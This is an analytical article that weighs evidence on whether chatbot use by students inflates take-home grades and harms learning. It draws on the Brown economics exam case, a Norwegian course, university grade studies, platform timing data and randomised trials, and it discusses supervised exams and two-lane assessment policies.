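Teachers who can't prove that a student used a chatbot can still move graded work into a supervised room. Marks have sometimes fallen sharply when courses have done this. In the best-known case, an economics course at Brown University in Rhode Island, the average fell from 96 on a take-home midterm to 49 on a supervised final in spring 2026. The professor blamed chatbots, and he was probably right about many of the students, but the fall in the average is weaker evidence for his explanation than it appears.

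### A take-home midterm at Brown

Roberto Serrano teaches Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced mathematical course for undergraduates at Brown University. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students on campus and wounded nine, including two of Serrano's students. *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that many students were still too traumatised to sit in a classroom, so Serrano set a take-home exam for the first time in his 34 years at Brown.

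The exam was closed-book, on the honour system, and students had an eleven-hour window for questions that Serrano expected to take two hours. He also made it harder than his earlier midterms, which had averaged between 65 and 80. This one averaged 96, and about 40 of the 86 students got full marks.

Serrano told the class that he suspected widespread cheating and would hold the final in person. If the grades on the final roughly matched those on the midterm, the midterm would count. Otherwise, he would void the midterm, and the final would make up 80% of the course grade. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine more skipped the final, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026).

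*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reconstructs the history of the course and analyses the anonymous scores of the 59 students who finished it.

| | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At home | In a supervised room |
| Time | Eleven-hour window | Three hours |
| Students | 86 | 59 |
| Average | 96 | 48.8 |
| Full marks | About 40 | None |

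Nineteen of the 59 students failed the final, even though Serrano had lowered the pass mark to 40, and three scored zero. He voided the midterm.

### Other explanations for the fall

Svrluga (2026) reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that Serrano considered it "basically impossible" to explain the results without massive cheating. But the two exams differed in more than supervision. At the supervised final, students had much less time, far more of their grade depended on the result, and they were sitting in a classroom a few months after the shooting. The final may also have been harder. Topaz and Bahl point out that these effects can't be separated from cheating by comparing the two averages.

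Research from before ChatGPT gives some idea of how large such effects can be. In one study cited by Topaz and Bahl, average exam scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 points lower under webcam supervision than in earlier, unsupervised terms, though some of that difference was probably also due to cheating. Topaz and Bahl made generous assumptions about the innocent explanations: 20 points for taking the midterm at home, 12 for a harder final and 6 for anxiety and the exam format. These add up to 38 points, but the 59 students' average fell by 47. The remaining nine points prove little, because the 12 points for difficulty are a guess and the final could have been hard enough to explain the rest of the drop.

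Serrano had no comparison group, such as a similar class that took the same final after a supervised midterm. No previous final in the course had averaged below 65, but earlier years are a poor comparison because this class was almost three times the usual size of about 30. Serrano suspects that students signed up because the syllabus promised take-home exams. They may have been weaker at mathematics than his usual students, or less interested in the subject.

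The withdrawals also complicate the comparison. If the 27 students left because they expected to fail, the average for the whole class would have been even lower than 48.8. About 22 of them (81%) had full marks on the midterm, compared with 23 of the 59 who stayed (39%). That is suspicious, because a student who had honestly earned 100 had less reason to fear another exam on the same course. However, some students may have left because they dreaded an exam in a classroom. The counts are also approximate, adding up to 45 perfect papers when Serrano reported about 40.

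Many students may have been unprepared because they had planned on a take-home final. This would help explain the low average on the final, but it makes the midterm average of 96 harder to explain, because a class that hadn't studied much would have had to earn it on an unusually hard exam without opening a book. Extra time helps with proofs, because a student who gets stuck can start again, but it helps less when the student doesn't know the material.

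### Midterm and final scores that barely matched

Individual students' scores are better evidence than the averages. A harder exam or a more nervous class would lower most scores by similar amounts, so the best students on the midterm should still have come near the top on the final. At Brown they often did not, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100.

Topaz and Bahl treat each score as the student's command of the material plus luck on the day. Suppose that command of the material has a standard deviation of σ across the class and luck has one of τ. If both exams measure the same thing, the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, should be

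σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With their assumed values of 12 points for σ and 7 for τ, the correlation comes to about 0.75. It would be lower in practice because scores were capped at 100, so the midterm couldn't separate the strongest students. After allowing for this and for the withdrawals, they expected a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.7, but the observed correlation was 0.06.

They then shuffled the final scores among the students many times. The real pairs of scores were no more closely related than the shuffled ones. The test had a more than 90% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the innocent explanations predict, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

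Some students may also have caught up between the exams while others gave up. To test this, Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which nobody cheated but students' command of the material rose or fell by very different amounts. Even when these changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, only two of 300 simulated classes had both a correlation as low and score changes as widely spread as Brown's. Explanations without cheating could reproduce the pattern more often if luck accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores, but then neither exam would have measured students' knowledge well.

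Before chatbots, unsupervised exams generally ranked students reasonably well. Topaz and Bahl cite a pandemic-era study of about 2,000 students in 18 courses, in which scores on unsupervised online exams correlated at 0.59 with the same students' scores under supervision. In a review of surveys, 55% of students admitted to cheating in online exams during the pandemic, up from 30% before it. But enough students did their own work, or cheated with limited success, for the rankings to stay reasonably similar.

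The near-zero correlation at Brown could mean that many midterm answers were not the students' own, or that the final tested quite different knowledge. In simulations where the two exams measured unrelated things and nobody cheated, 22% to 41% of classes matched Brown's, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. But Serrano wrote both exams for the same course, and Topaz and Bahl know of no public account of a change in the material. Outside help with the midterm is therefore the more likely explanation, though the scores can't show whether it came from a chatbot or from classmates.

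### What the exam papers showed

The answers are more direct evidence of chatbot use. One question had a short, direct proof, but many students gave a convoluted proof by contradiction, which assumes that a statement is false and shows that this leads to an impossibility. When Serrano and his graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it produced the same convoluted argument. One student might have thought of it independently, but it is very unlikely that dozens did.

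Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, 2026). They may have copied from one another or shared a chatbot's answers. Either would have broken the rules and weakened the link between the midterm and the final.

Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl give no number, because their method could not reliably estimate the share of students who had used AI, even in simulated classes where they knew the true share. A large fall in one student's score doesn't prove cheating, as an honest student can do badly on one exam. The highest mark in the final, 95, went to a student who had also scored 95 on the midterm.

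Brown's academic code committee asked Serrano for a separate complaint against each suspected student, with copies of their exams. The university said in July that he had not supplied the details it needed. Voiding the midterm meant Serrano did not have to prove a case against any student, but it also took away the marks of students who had done the exam honestly.

### Five years of one course in Norway

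A compulsory course makes a better comparison in one respect, because students can't join or avoid it based on the exam. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) follows such a course, on organisational theory and leadership, at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took a written exam at home and could use any resources, including chatbots once these became available. In 2025 the university responded to AI by moving the exam to a supervised room and forbidding all aids. Over the five years, 1,066 students took the exam.

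The questions changed each year but kept the same format and tested the same skills, mainly applying theories to a case and writing a reasoned argument. The lead examiner and the grading criteria stayed the same. Before marking the 2025 exams, the examiners discussed the risk of penalising students for prose less polished than examiners were used to seeing in take-home exams.

Between about 3% and 6% of students failed in each of the take-home years, compared with 18.4% in 2025. Fewer students got a B or C, slightly more got an E, and the share with an A hardly changed. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* interprets this as a sign that chatbots had helped weaker students pass, while the strongest students had not needed them. The take-home exam allowed AI, so using a chatbot broke no rules.

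The earlier failure rates are a problem for this explanation. The students of 2021 and 2022 had little or no access to chatbots, and very few of them failed. If chatbots had been keeping many students above the pass mark, failures should have dropped steeply when chatbots arrived. Instead, the failure rate stayed between about 3% and 6%, rising slightly until 2023 and falling in 2024. Chatbots may explain the fall in 2024, but it was at most three percentage points, while the rise in 2025 was at least 12.

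The exam format may therefore account for most of that rise. Students in the exam hall had limited time to write and had to remember theories they could have looked up at home, with or without a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge the effects of time limits, exam anxiety and the loss of all reference material, and they had no record of which students had used AI.

However, the take-home exams may have concealed a larger effect of chatbots. Students in 2024 may have relied on chatbots throughout the term, learned less than the 2021 students as a result, and then used them in the exam to make up the difference. Failure rates would have stayed low until the university took the chatbots away. The researchers raise this kind of dependence as a possibility. There was no supervised exam in 2021 or 2022 for comparison. If there had been one and about 18% had failed it too, the exam format would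 be the likely cause.

### Why lower marks don't show whether students learned more

A supervised exam gives a teacher better information about what students can do unaided. That can protect the value of a degree, because employers and teachers of later courses can trust the grade more. But students don't necessarily learn more. Marks can fall whether students are learning more or less, as these invented figures show.

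| | Take-home year | Supervised year, more learning | Supervised year, less learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the teacher records | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Mark without help | 55 | 60 | 50 |

In both supervised years, the teacher sees a sharp drop from 90. Only the second row shows whether the class learned more than the one before, and nobody measured it in the take-home year.

At Brown, students expected take-home exams until Serrano announced the change after the midterm. They had some time to catch up, and a few may have studied hard because of the announcement, but the final mostly showed what students had or hadn't learned under the old arrangement. The 18 who dropped the course missed whatever they would have learned in the rest of it. In Norway, the class of 2025 may have studied harder than earlier classes because it faced a closed-book exam, but the earlier classes never took one.

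Serrano's colleague Sylvia Kuo, who also teaches economics at Brown, told the student newspaper that her students' exam scores had fallen in the past year, although the content of the exams had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. She believes students no longer learn enough from their homework to do well in exams. Her observation bears more directly on learning because it compares exams with exams, not with take-home work. But the article gives no scores, and her students may have changed in other ways.

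A university could test whether supervision itself helps by randomly assigning sections of a course to a supervised or take-home midterm. It would announce the assignments on the first day and give everyone the same unaided test at the end. Serrano's course and the Norwegian one changed for practical reasons, not as experiments.

### The return to exam rooms

Some teachers returned to paper within months of ChatGPT's release. In August 2023, Gecker reported that Bonnie MacKellar, who teaches computer science at St. John's University in New York, would have students in introductory courses write their code by hand and count paper exams for more of the grade. By 2025, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that teachers across the United States were replacing writing assignments with in-class tests, according to Fortune (2026).

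Many courses at Aarhus University in Denmark are replacing take-home assignments with on-site and oral exams. The university newspaper, Omnibus, found this when it asked the boards responsible for degree programmes (*Artificial intelligence forces several degree programmes at Aarhus University to change exams*).

Topaz and Bahl note that the number of take-home finals scheduled at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026. But since 1893, the university's honour code had kept teachers from supervising classroom exams, and students had promised not to cheat. In May 2026, the faculty voted to require supervision from 1 July.

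According to *Princeton in Shambles Over AI Cheating* (Wilkins, 2026), the dean, Michael Gordin, wrote that many students and teachers had come forward because they believed cheating in classroom exams was widespread. One senior described students switching to another window on their laptops, using phones under the desk or taking them to the bathroom. In a survey of about 500 seniors the year before, just over 27% admitted to cheating with a chatbot. Holding an exam in a classroom therefore does little to prevent chatbot use unless someone supervises it. A student-run committee still decides whether an accused student broke the honour code.

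Stanford, which also has an honour code, moved more gradually. In spring 2025 it permitted supervised exams only in a pilot, according to the description of one participating course, *Economic Analysis I*. This year it began allowing them more generally, Svrluga reports. Supervision is also becoming harder, because students can now buy calculators and glasses with built-in cameras and AI, and invigilators may be less likely to notice the glasses than a phone.

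Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, another Brown economist, has seen "perfect performance" on homework alongside poor performance in tests, and has cut the weight of homework in the course grade. Serrano will give it no weight, though some students may then stop doing it.

Supervised exams also test a narrower range of skills. Serrano used to value take-home exams because they let him set harder questions, and researchers have often recommended them for testing analysis and evaluation. *Self-paced assessment approach combining robustness against and learning with generative AI* (2026), a paper on a programming course for trainee teachers, warns that fear of AI could push universities back to traditional written end-of-course exams.

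### Australia's two lanes

Australia has tried to avoid deciding course by course whether to supervise assessments. The University of Sydney sorts them into two "lanes", secure and open. Students do secure assessments, such as oral exams or exams in a hall, under supervision, and the university relies on these to establish what they can do. In open assessments, such as essays and projects done at home, students may use AI, and teachers are meant to help them use it well. The university doesn't ban chatbots from open work because it doesn't believe it could enforce the ban.

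In 2024 the national regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), asked every higher education provider for a plan to deal with the risks AI poses to the integrity of its degrees. TEQSA's later guidance lets a university secure assessment in each subject, at selected points across a whole degree, or through a combination of the two, and it doesn't require an exam in every subject. Under the degree-wide approach, an engineering student might be assessed in some subjects entirely through open projects, then complete a supervised design task at the end of each year that draws on all those subjects.

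The idea has spread beyond Australia. Ansari's review finds policies converging on two-lane designs and on scales that set how much AI each task allows. Only two of its 55 documents promote secure assessment alone, while 31 promote more than one kind of assessment. A secure task shows what a student can do unaided, while an open one shows the quality of the work they can produce with the tools available.

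A two-lane system, in which some assessments are secure and others open, needs less supervision than replacing every piece of coursework with an exam, and it leaves room for long essays and projects. But it depends heavily on students using the open work to practise for the secure work. If the secure assessments come only once a year, a student can have a chatbot write every essay until then, and the student and teacher may both discover the problem too late to fix it easily.

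## Grades, study time and exam scores before and after ChatGPT

Neither the Brown course nor the Norwegian one had a comparison group, so their results can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes. Larger studies build a comparison group from university records. Three of them compare grades in hundreds or thousands of courses before and after ChatGPT and find increases that are modest or hard to distinguish from zero. Records of study time and supervised test scores give more reason to worry about learning, although none of this evidence comes from an experiment.

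### Comparing two changes

Grades at American universities were rising long before ChatGPT, so a higher average in 2025 than in 2022 is weak evidence that chatbots raised grades. Researchers therefore use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that chatbots could easily affect and the change in a group that chatbots could affect less, then subtract the second change from the first. Here is an invented example.

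| | Average before ChatGPT | Average after ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay courses | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| Exam courses | 75 | 77 | +2 |

The estimated effect of chatbots is 4 − 2 = 2 marks. The subtraction removes the two marks that both kinds of course gained, which might be due to more lenient marking or better-prepared students. The essay courses' higher starting averages don't affect the estimate.

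The method assumes that, without chatbots, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. If teachers of essay courses were already becoming lenient faster than other teachers, the extra two marks might have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. The method also misses anything that affects both groups equally. If chatbots led students to skip the reading in every course, and marks fell equally everywhere, the estimated effect would be zero.

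Most American courses combine homework with exams, so the two American studies rate each course's exposure to chatbots from 0 to 1 and report the effect of full exposure compared with none. Few courses are at either end of the scale, so the effect in a typical course is smaller than the reported one.

### More A grades at a Texas university

Chirikov found that grades in Texas rose most where homework counted for more. The study followed 319 courses, with 507,076 enrolments, every autumn from 2018 to 2025. Chirikov used a language model to list the tasks students had to do, based on each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A course's exposure was the share of those tasks that involved writing or coding.

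After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course with only writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. This is a large change, since 44% of grades were A's in 2022. But in the average course only 24% of tasks were writing or coding, which implies about three extra A's per 100 students (0.24 × 13 ≈ 3.1). The average grade, on the four-point American scale, rose by 0.12 more in a course with only writing and coding tasks than in one with none. Most of the extra A's seem to have replaced A−'s and B+'s, and the share of D's and F's did not clearly change.

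The homework result is the main evidence that chatbots were doing students' work. In courses where homework made up 30% of the grade or less, exposure raised the share of A's by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Where homework counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger. Real learning gains or an influx of stronger students should have raised grades in exam-based courses too. Chirikov also looked at courses with more oral presentations, which a chatbot can draft but can't give, and found no effect on grades.

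This evidence is still indirect, because Chirikov had no data on which students used chatbots or on what anyone knew at the end of a course. A real improvement in writing could also produce some of the same pattern, since it might show mainly in essays and many exams hardly test writing. The additional 16 points could plausibly be anything from about 4 to 29, and the corresponding difference in average grades was not statistically significant.

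### Little change at a Midwestern university

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan found a much smaller effect in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. They used records of 138,386 students at a large public university in the Midwest from 2016 to 2025, and measured exposure by the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work. Their main estimates cover 1,391 courses that had a syllabus from 2019 and grades from both before and after ChatGPT.

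They chose 2019 because of the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021 most courses moved online, more of the grade came from take-home work, and teachers probably marked more leniently. ChatGPT arrived before these effects had clearly worn off. Nobody knows how much of the disruption lasted, so the researchers calculated both extremes. Their estimate of the chatbot effect is

β₁ − λβ₂

Here β₁ is the change in the grade gap between exposed and unexposed courses from before the pandemic to after ChatGPT, β₂ is the change from before the pandemic to the pandemic years, and λ is the share of the pandemic change that lasted. The estimates are 0.010 grade points for β₁ and −0.060 for β₂. If the pandemic's effect disappeared (λ = 0), chatbots raised grades by 0.010 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If all of it lasted (λ = 1), they raised grades by 0.071 points after rounding, which is statistically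 significant.

Even the higher figure is small, since the step from B− to B is 0.3 points. The researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.11 points in fully exposed courses. Average grades at the university rose by 0.14 points between the years before the pandemic and those after ChatGPT, about as fast as they were already rising. Failures and withdrawals did not change measurably in exposed courses. The share of A's in those courses rose by 11 or 3 percentage points, depending on which of two assumptions is made about the pandemic, but it had been rising since 2016.

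Chatbots could change which students get good grades without changing the average. If they let weak students hand in strong essays, scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college entrance tests, should become worse at predicting grades, especially in courses with a lot of take-home work. Before the pandemic, a student with 100 more SAT points than a classmate earned 0.21 more grade points on average. That link has since weakened across the university, but the researchers found no sign that it weakened more in courses with a lot of take-home work, and they could rule out an extra decline of more than about a sixth. The university stopped requiring test scores for students entering from 2021, but the result was similar among those who had entered earlier.

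This is reassuring about how well grades rank students, but less so about how much students learn. Entrance tests measure what students knew before university. If everyone in a writing course learned less than earlier classes did, the students with the highest SAT scores could still get the best grades.

Teachers may have prevented a bigger rise in grades by changing their courses. Before the pandemic, the typical student took courses in which half or less of the grade came from exposed work. That share rose to nearly 100% in autumn 2020, fell to about 60% by the time ChatGPT was released, and has since stayed between 50% and 63%. Most of the return to supervised work therefore happened before ChatGPT's release, as courses recovered from the pandemic. Teachers may also have raised their standards for take-home work, which wouldn't appear in a syllabus.

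The study can't prove that chatbots had no effect. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated that a slow drift between the two kinds of course, unrelated to chatbots, could bias their estimate by 0.12 grade points, which is as large as the whole effect in Texas. Their checks on earlier years had only a 50% chance of detecting a drift of that size.

### Fewer failures at an Israeli university

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compared two groups of courses at a leading Israeli university. In the exposed group, at least 40% of the grade came from coursework done at home, take-home exams or presentations. In the other group, these made up at most 10%, and the rest came from lab work and in-class exams. The records cover about 37,000 students from 2018–19 to 2023–24, and the researchers could compare a student's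 grades across the two kinds of course.

Grades in exposed courses rose by an extra 0.9 points out of 100 in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 1.3 in the second. Weaker students gained most, and the probability of failing fell by 30%. But the two groups of courses were very different. Exposed courses averaged 36 students, compared with 78 in the others, and were less often compulsory. When the researchers matched each exposed course with a similar exam-based one, the gains shrank to 0.6 and 0.5 points, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

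Grades rose only in courses where teachers did not have to fit marks to a standard distribution. This is to be expected, because teachers who give a fixed share of each grade will report much the same average however good the essays are. A stable average in a course graded this way is therefore no evidence that students are doing their own work.

The study also looked for later effects on learning. Students who took their first-year courses after ChatGPT's release scored 0.9 points higher than earlier students in second-year courses where they could use chatbots, and 9.2 points lower in exam-based courses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between courses and between students, the 9.2-point gap shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This adjusted estimate is consistent with a small loss or none, though Hausman and colleagues conclude that early experience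 with AI undermines basic skills.

### Why the grade studies disagree

| | Chirikov | Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | Hausman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of exposure | Share of tasks that are writing or coding | Share of the grade from unsupervised work | At least 40% of the grade from home-based work or presentations |
| Rise in average grade | 0.12 out of 4 | 0.01 to 0.07 out of 4 | 0.5 to 1.3 out of 100 |
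| Clearest change | More A's | None under both pandemic assumptions | Fewer failures |

The studies partly disagree because they count different courses as exposed to ChatGPT. The Texas study counts an essay in a supervised exam as exposed, but the Midwestern study doesn't. The Israeli study counts presentations as exposed, while Chirikov used them as a placebo test, where no effect should appear.

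The choice of baseline year matters at least as much. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues measured exposure from the syllabuses of 2020 to 2022 instead of 2019, their lower estimate rose from 0.010 to 0.115 grade points, almost the same as the Texas figure. Some courses had moved to take-home work only for the pandemic, which made them look more exposed than they normally were. Chirikov measured exposure in the Texas study from 2022 syllabuses. The Texas results hold up without the autumn 2020 grades and when the data start in 2021, but both checks still use the 2022 syllabuses.

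The pandemic may also have distorted the Israeli comparison. Chirikov points out that courses based on home assignments and courses based on exams may have returned to normal teaching in different ways, just as ChatGPT appeared. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues add that courses could switch groups between years, and that the study's strictest analyses showed no significant effect.

The Midwestern study takes its syllabuses from an archive run by one college of the university, which lacks some of the largest programmes, including business and computer science. Most teachers upload their syllabuses voluntarily. The teachers who upload them may also be the ones who redesigned their assignments, in which case the effect elsewhere would be larger.

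Differences in grading probably explain some of the rest. Only about 3% of grades at the Texas university were D's or F's in 2022, so chatbots could prevent few failures there. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the three sets of estimates on a common scale, most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The studies suggest that chatbots have raised average grades by a fraction of the step between one grade and the next.

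Some students' grades can change a lot even when the average changes little. If one student in ten gained a full grade point through a chatbot and the others' grades stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.1. A course grade can also barely change while a student's unaided exam mark falls, as the earlier example of homework and exam weights showed.

### Less time on word problems

ALEKS, an online mathematics platform from the publisher McGraw Hill, records how long students take on each problem. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million of these records from 2015 to 2025, from fifth-grade mathematics (about age ten) to college algebra. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has a commercial interest in research on its platform, although a finding that students bypass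 its exercises is unlikely to help sales.

The study compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on the screen. Among college students, time spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. Fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use chatbots, showed no detectable change. Time spent on graph problems stayed stable. College students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, so the true effect may be larger.

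The researchers used a placement test to check whether students had become more efficient, perhaps because a chatbot explained the method well. More than 400 American colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. In the unsupervised tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems, while in the supervised tests they did not change. If students had become faster at word problems in general, they should have been faster in both. The study has no equivalent comparison for practice sessions, where the 26.9% fall occurred.

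The researchers also used the test to measure learning. The software chooses most questions based on the student's earlier answers, but assigns about one in 30 regardless of them. On these questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% with supervision and rose by 85% without it.

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose 60% of students would have answered correctly without chatbots, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 25% fall would bring the odds to 1.125, or about 53% correct. An 85% rise would bring them to about 2.8, or 74% correct. The supervised estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%.

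Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains why the two results went in opposite directions. Chatbot use during the unsupervised test is the obvious explanation for the rise, but the fall under supervision could have a different cause. The retention data begin in mid-2020, so the baseline comes entirely from the pandemic years. Students who took the test in 2025 had spent part of their earlier schooling in the pandemic, which might have harmed their work on word problems more than their work on graphs. The mix of colleges that require supervision may also have changed.

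The study-time data and the placement-test data also cover different students, so the researchers can't check what a student who rushed through practice later remembered. The fall in scores under supervision is what one would expect if chatbots replaced useful practice, but it is much weaker evidence than the millions of records on study time.

### Lower exam marks among suspected users

The Purdue programming course has homework and exam records for the same students. Racovan and colleagues compared the suspicion score their software gave each student with the student's marks on supervised written exams in six spring terms between 2020 and 2026.

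| Average suspicion score | Average exam mark |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 73.6% |
| 5–9 | 68.7% |
| 10–14 | 65.8% |
| 15–19 | 60.0% |
| 25–29 | 55.9% |
| Above 50 | 42.5% |

The first group has 2,780 students, but some of the groups with high scores have five or fewer. The manual review in 2026 gives firmer evidence. Students who showed strong evidence of AI use in at least one assignment averaged 61.9% in the exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Those with a single suspicious assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

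These differences don't show how much the chatbots harmed learning, because students who already found programming hard may have relied on them more. Racovan and colleagues did not adjust for students' earlier grades or programming experience.

Results from the terms before ChatGPT rule out the possibility that the software merely mistook weak programming for AI use. If it had, higher suspicion scores should have gone with lower exam marks in those terms, but the correlation was slightly positive in 2020 and close to zero in 2022. It then became negative, reaching −0.24 in 2024 and −0.54 in 2026. Part of this change is due to the lack of high suspicion scores in the early years.

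The correlation was −0.52 at both midterms in the 2026 term, which fits the researchers' explanation less well. If students had been falling further behind with each assignment that AI did for them, the correlation should probably have strengthened by the second midterm. Either relying on AI had already set students back by the first midterm, or many of them had started out weaker.

An earlier study, *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024), had the same difficulty. It recorded whether students used AI to write case studies, then compared their exam scores. It measured AI use before the exam, so low scores could not have caused that use. The paper acknowledges, however, that poor prior knowledge or low engagement could lead to both. Among students repeating the exam, those who used AI improved less than those who didn't. This comparison takes earlier performance into account, but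 students chose whether to use AI on the second attempt, and those who did may have been less willing to study.

### Secondary pupils in China

The strongest before-and-after evidence on exam scores comes from secondary schools, not universities. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, using up to 30 months of homework records and monthly closed-book exam results for each pupil. In June 2025 the pupils reported when they had first used a chatbot, and about 80% had used one by then. The researchers compared the change in each user's results after they started using chatbots with the change over the same months among pupils who never used them.

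After about six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam. These entrance-exam estimates are less certain because each pupil takes the exams only once or twice.

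This design handles selection much better than the Purdue comparison. Before users started using chatbots, their exam scores were almost the same as non-users' and were moving in parallel with them, so it wasn't mainly weaker pupils who took up chatbots. Some pupils could still have lost interest in school, stopped studying and started using a chatbot in the same month. If that explained the drop in users' scores, similar drops should have been common in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used chatbots and most who lost interest would have been non-users. But in the whole sample, only five pupils who weren't using chatbots had their scores fall that far within six months.

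The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The 20% fall equals 1.4 SD, which is high partly because average scores across seven to nine subjects vary less than scores in one subject. In mathematics alone the fall was 0.84 SD, still very large when the cut in homework reduced total study time by only 5% or 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually effective practice and that pupils probably used chatbots for other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the figure needs confirmation from other schools before anyone relies on it.

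How pupils used the chatbots seems to have mattered a great deal. After more than five months, 81% of users were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user. Their homework scores were high and their exam scores were low, as one would expect if the chatbots were doing the work for them. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes scored higher on homework than non-users who took equally long, and about the same on exams. These users' exam scores had been about average before they started using chatbots, so they weren't simply the best pupils. However, their parents may have supervised them more closely, or they may have known better how to learn with a chatbot, so making the other pupils spend longer on homework might not have the same result.

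The estimated loss also rose with reported use, from 5% among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% among those who used it for five hours or more. Pupils chose their own hours, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison over time. University students are older, choose their courses and have fewer compulsory exercises, so the county's figures don't apply directly to them.

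### What the records imply for supervision

These records support using supervised assessment to find out what students know. On the American placement test, scores on word problems after ChatGPT's release rose among unsupervised students and fell among supervised ones. A college that looked only at the unsupervised results would have thought its new students were better prepared than before. In Texas, exposure to chatbots barely raised grades where homework counted for little. Giving more weight to supervised work should therefore make grades more trustworthy.

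The records give less reason to think that exams make students do their own practice. The Chinese pupils sat closed-book exams every month and faced entrance exams that would decide which school or college they could attend, but most AI users still rushed through their homework. At Purdue, students had three supervised exams a term, yet staff found strong evidence that nearly half of the students had used AI.

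One possible reason is that the damage was hard to notice. Strömberg and colleagues point out that exam scores fell gradually while homework scores rose. Each teacher usually saw results in only one subject, where a drop of that size was unusual but not extraordinary. Pupils may not have realised that chatbots were the cause. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, so pupils or teachers may have started to adapt. A university could compare each student's homework and supervised marks early in the term and talk to those with a large gap, though none of these studies tested whether that would help.

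None of them compared how much students learn with more and less supervision, either. Researchers could get closer to an answer with university records. Suppose some first-year courses move from take-home work to supervised exams, others don't, and all their students later take the same second-year course with a supervised exam. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare the change in marks on that exam between the two groups. Students or teachers might still have chosen the courses that moved for reasons that also affect learning, a problem that random assignment would avoid.

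## Trials that compare free chatbot access with none

Randomised trials that let some students use a chatbot and forbid it to the rest come closest to testing a ban on use, but their results conflict. Students at Middlebury College in Vermont who studied with access to ChatGPT scored about 0.2 SD higher a week later than those who studied without it. On analytics courses in China, students with ChatGPT did better in practice but worse in the exam. Trials in Nottingham and Munich found almost no difference. Differences in the tasks, and in whether students let the chatbot do them, probably explain much of the disagreement. Several of the trials are too small to be conclusive on their own.

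### Higher scores at Middlebury College

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone received a short introductory text and could search the web. Students chosen by lottery could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers. The others worked in a separate room where AI was forbidden. Two supervisors watched each room.

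All the students then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, again unaided. Nobody had told them about this second round, and none of them said they had studied for it.

On the first test, students without AI answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 SD. A week later, students without AI averaged 50.0%, and those with access scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. Each gain amounts to about four-tenths of a question. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.53 SD on the first test, and from just below zero to 0.44 SD on the second. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in also rated the essays written without help 0.24 SD higher for students who had been given AI access, with similar uncertainty.

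Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so extra time does not explain why the students with AI learned more. They spent a smaller share of the time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more.

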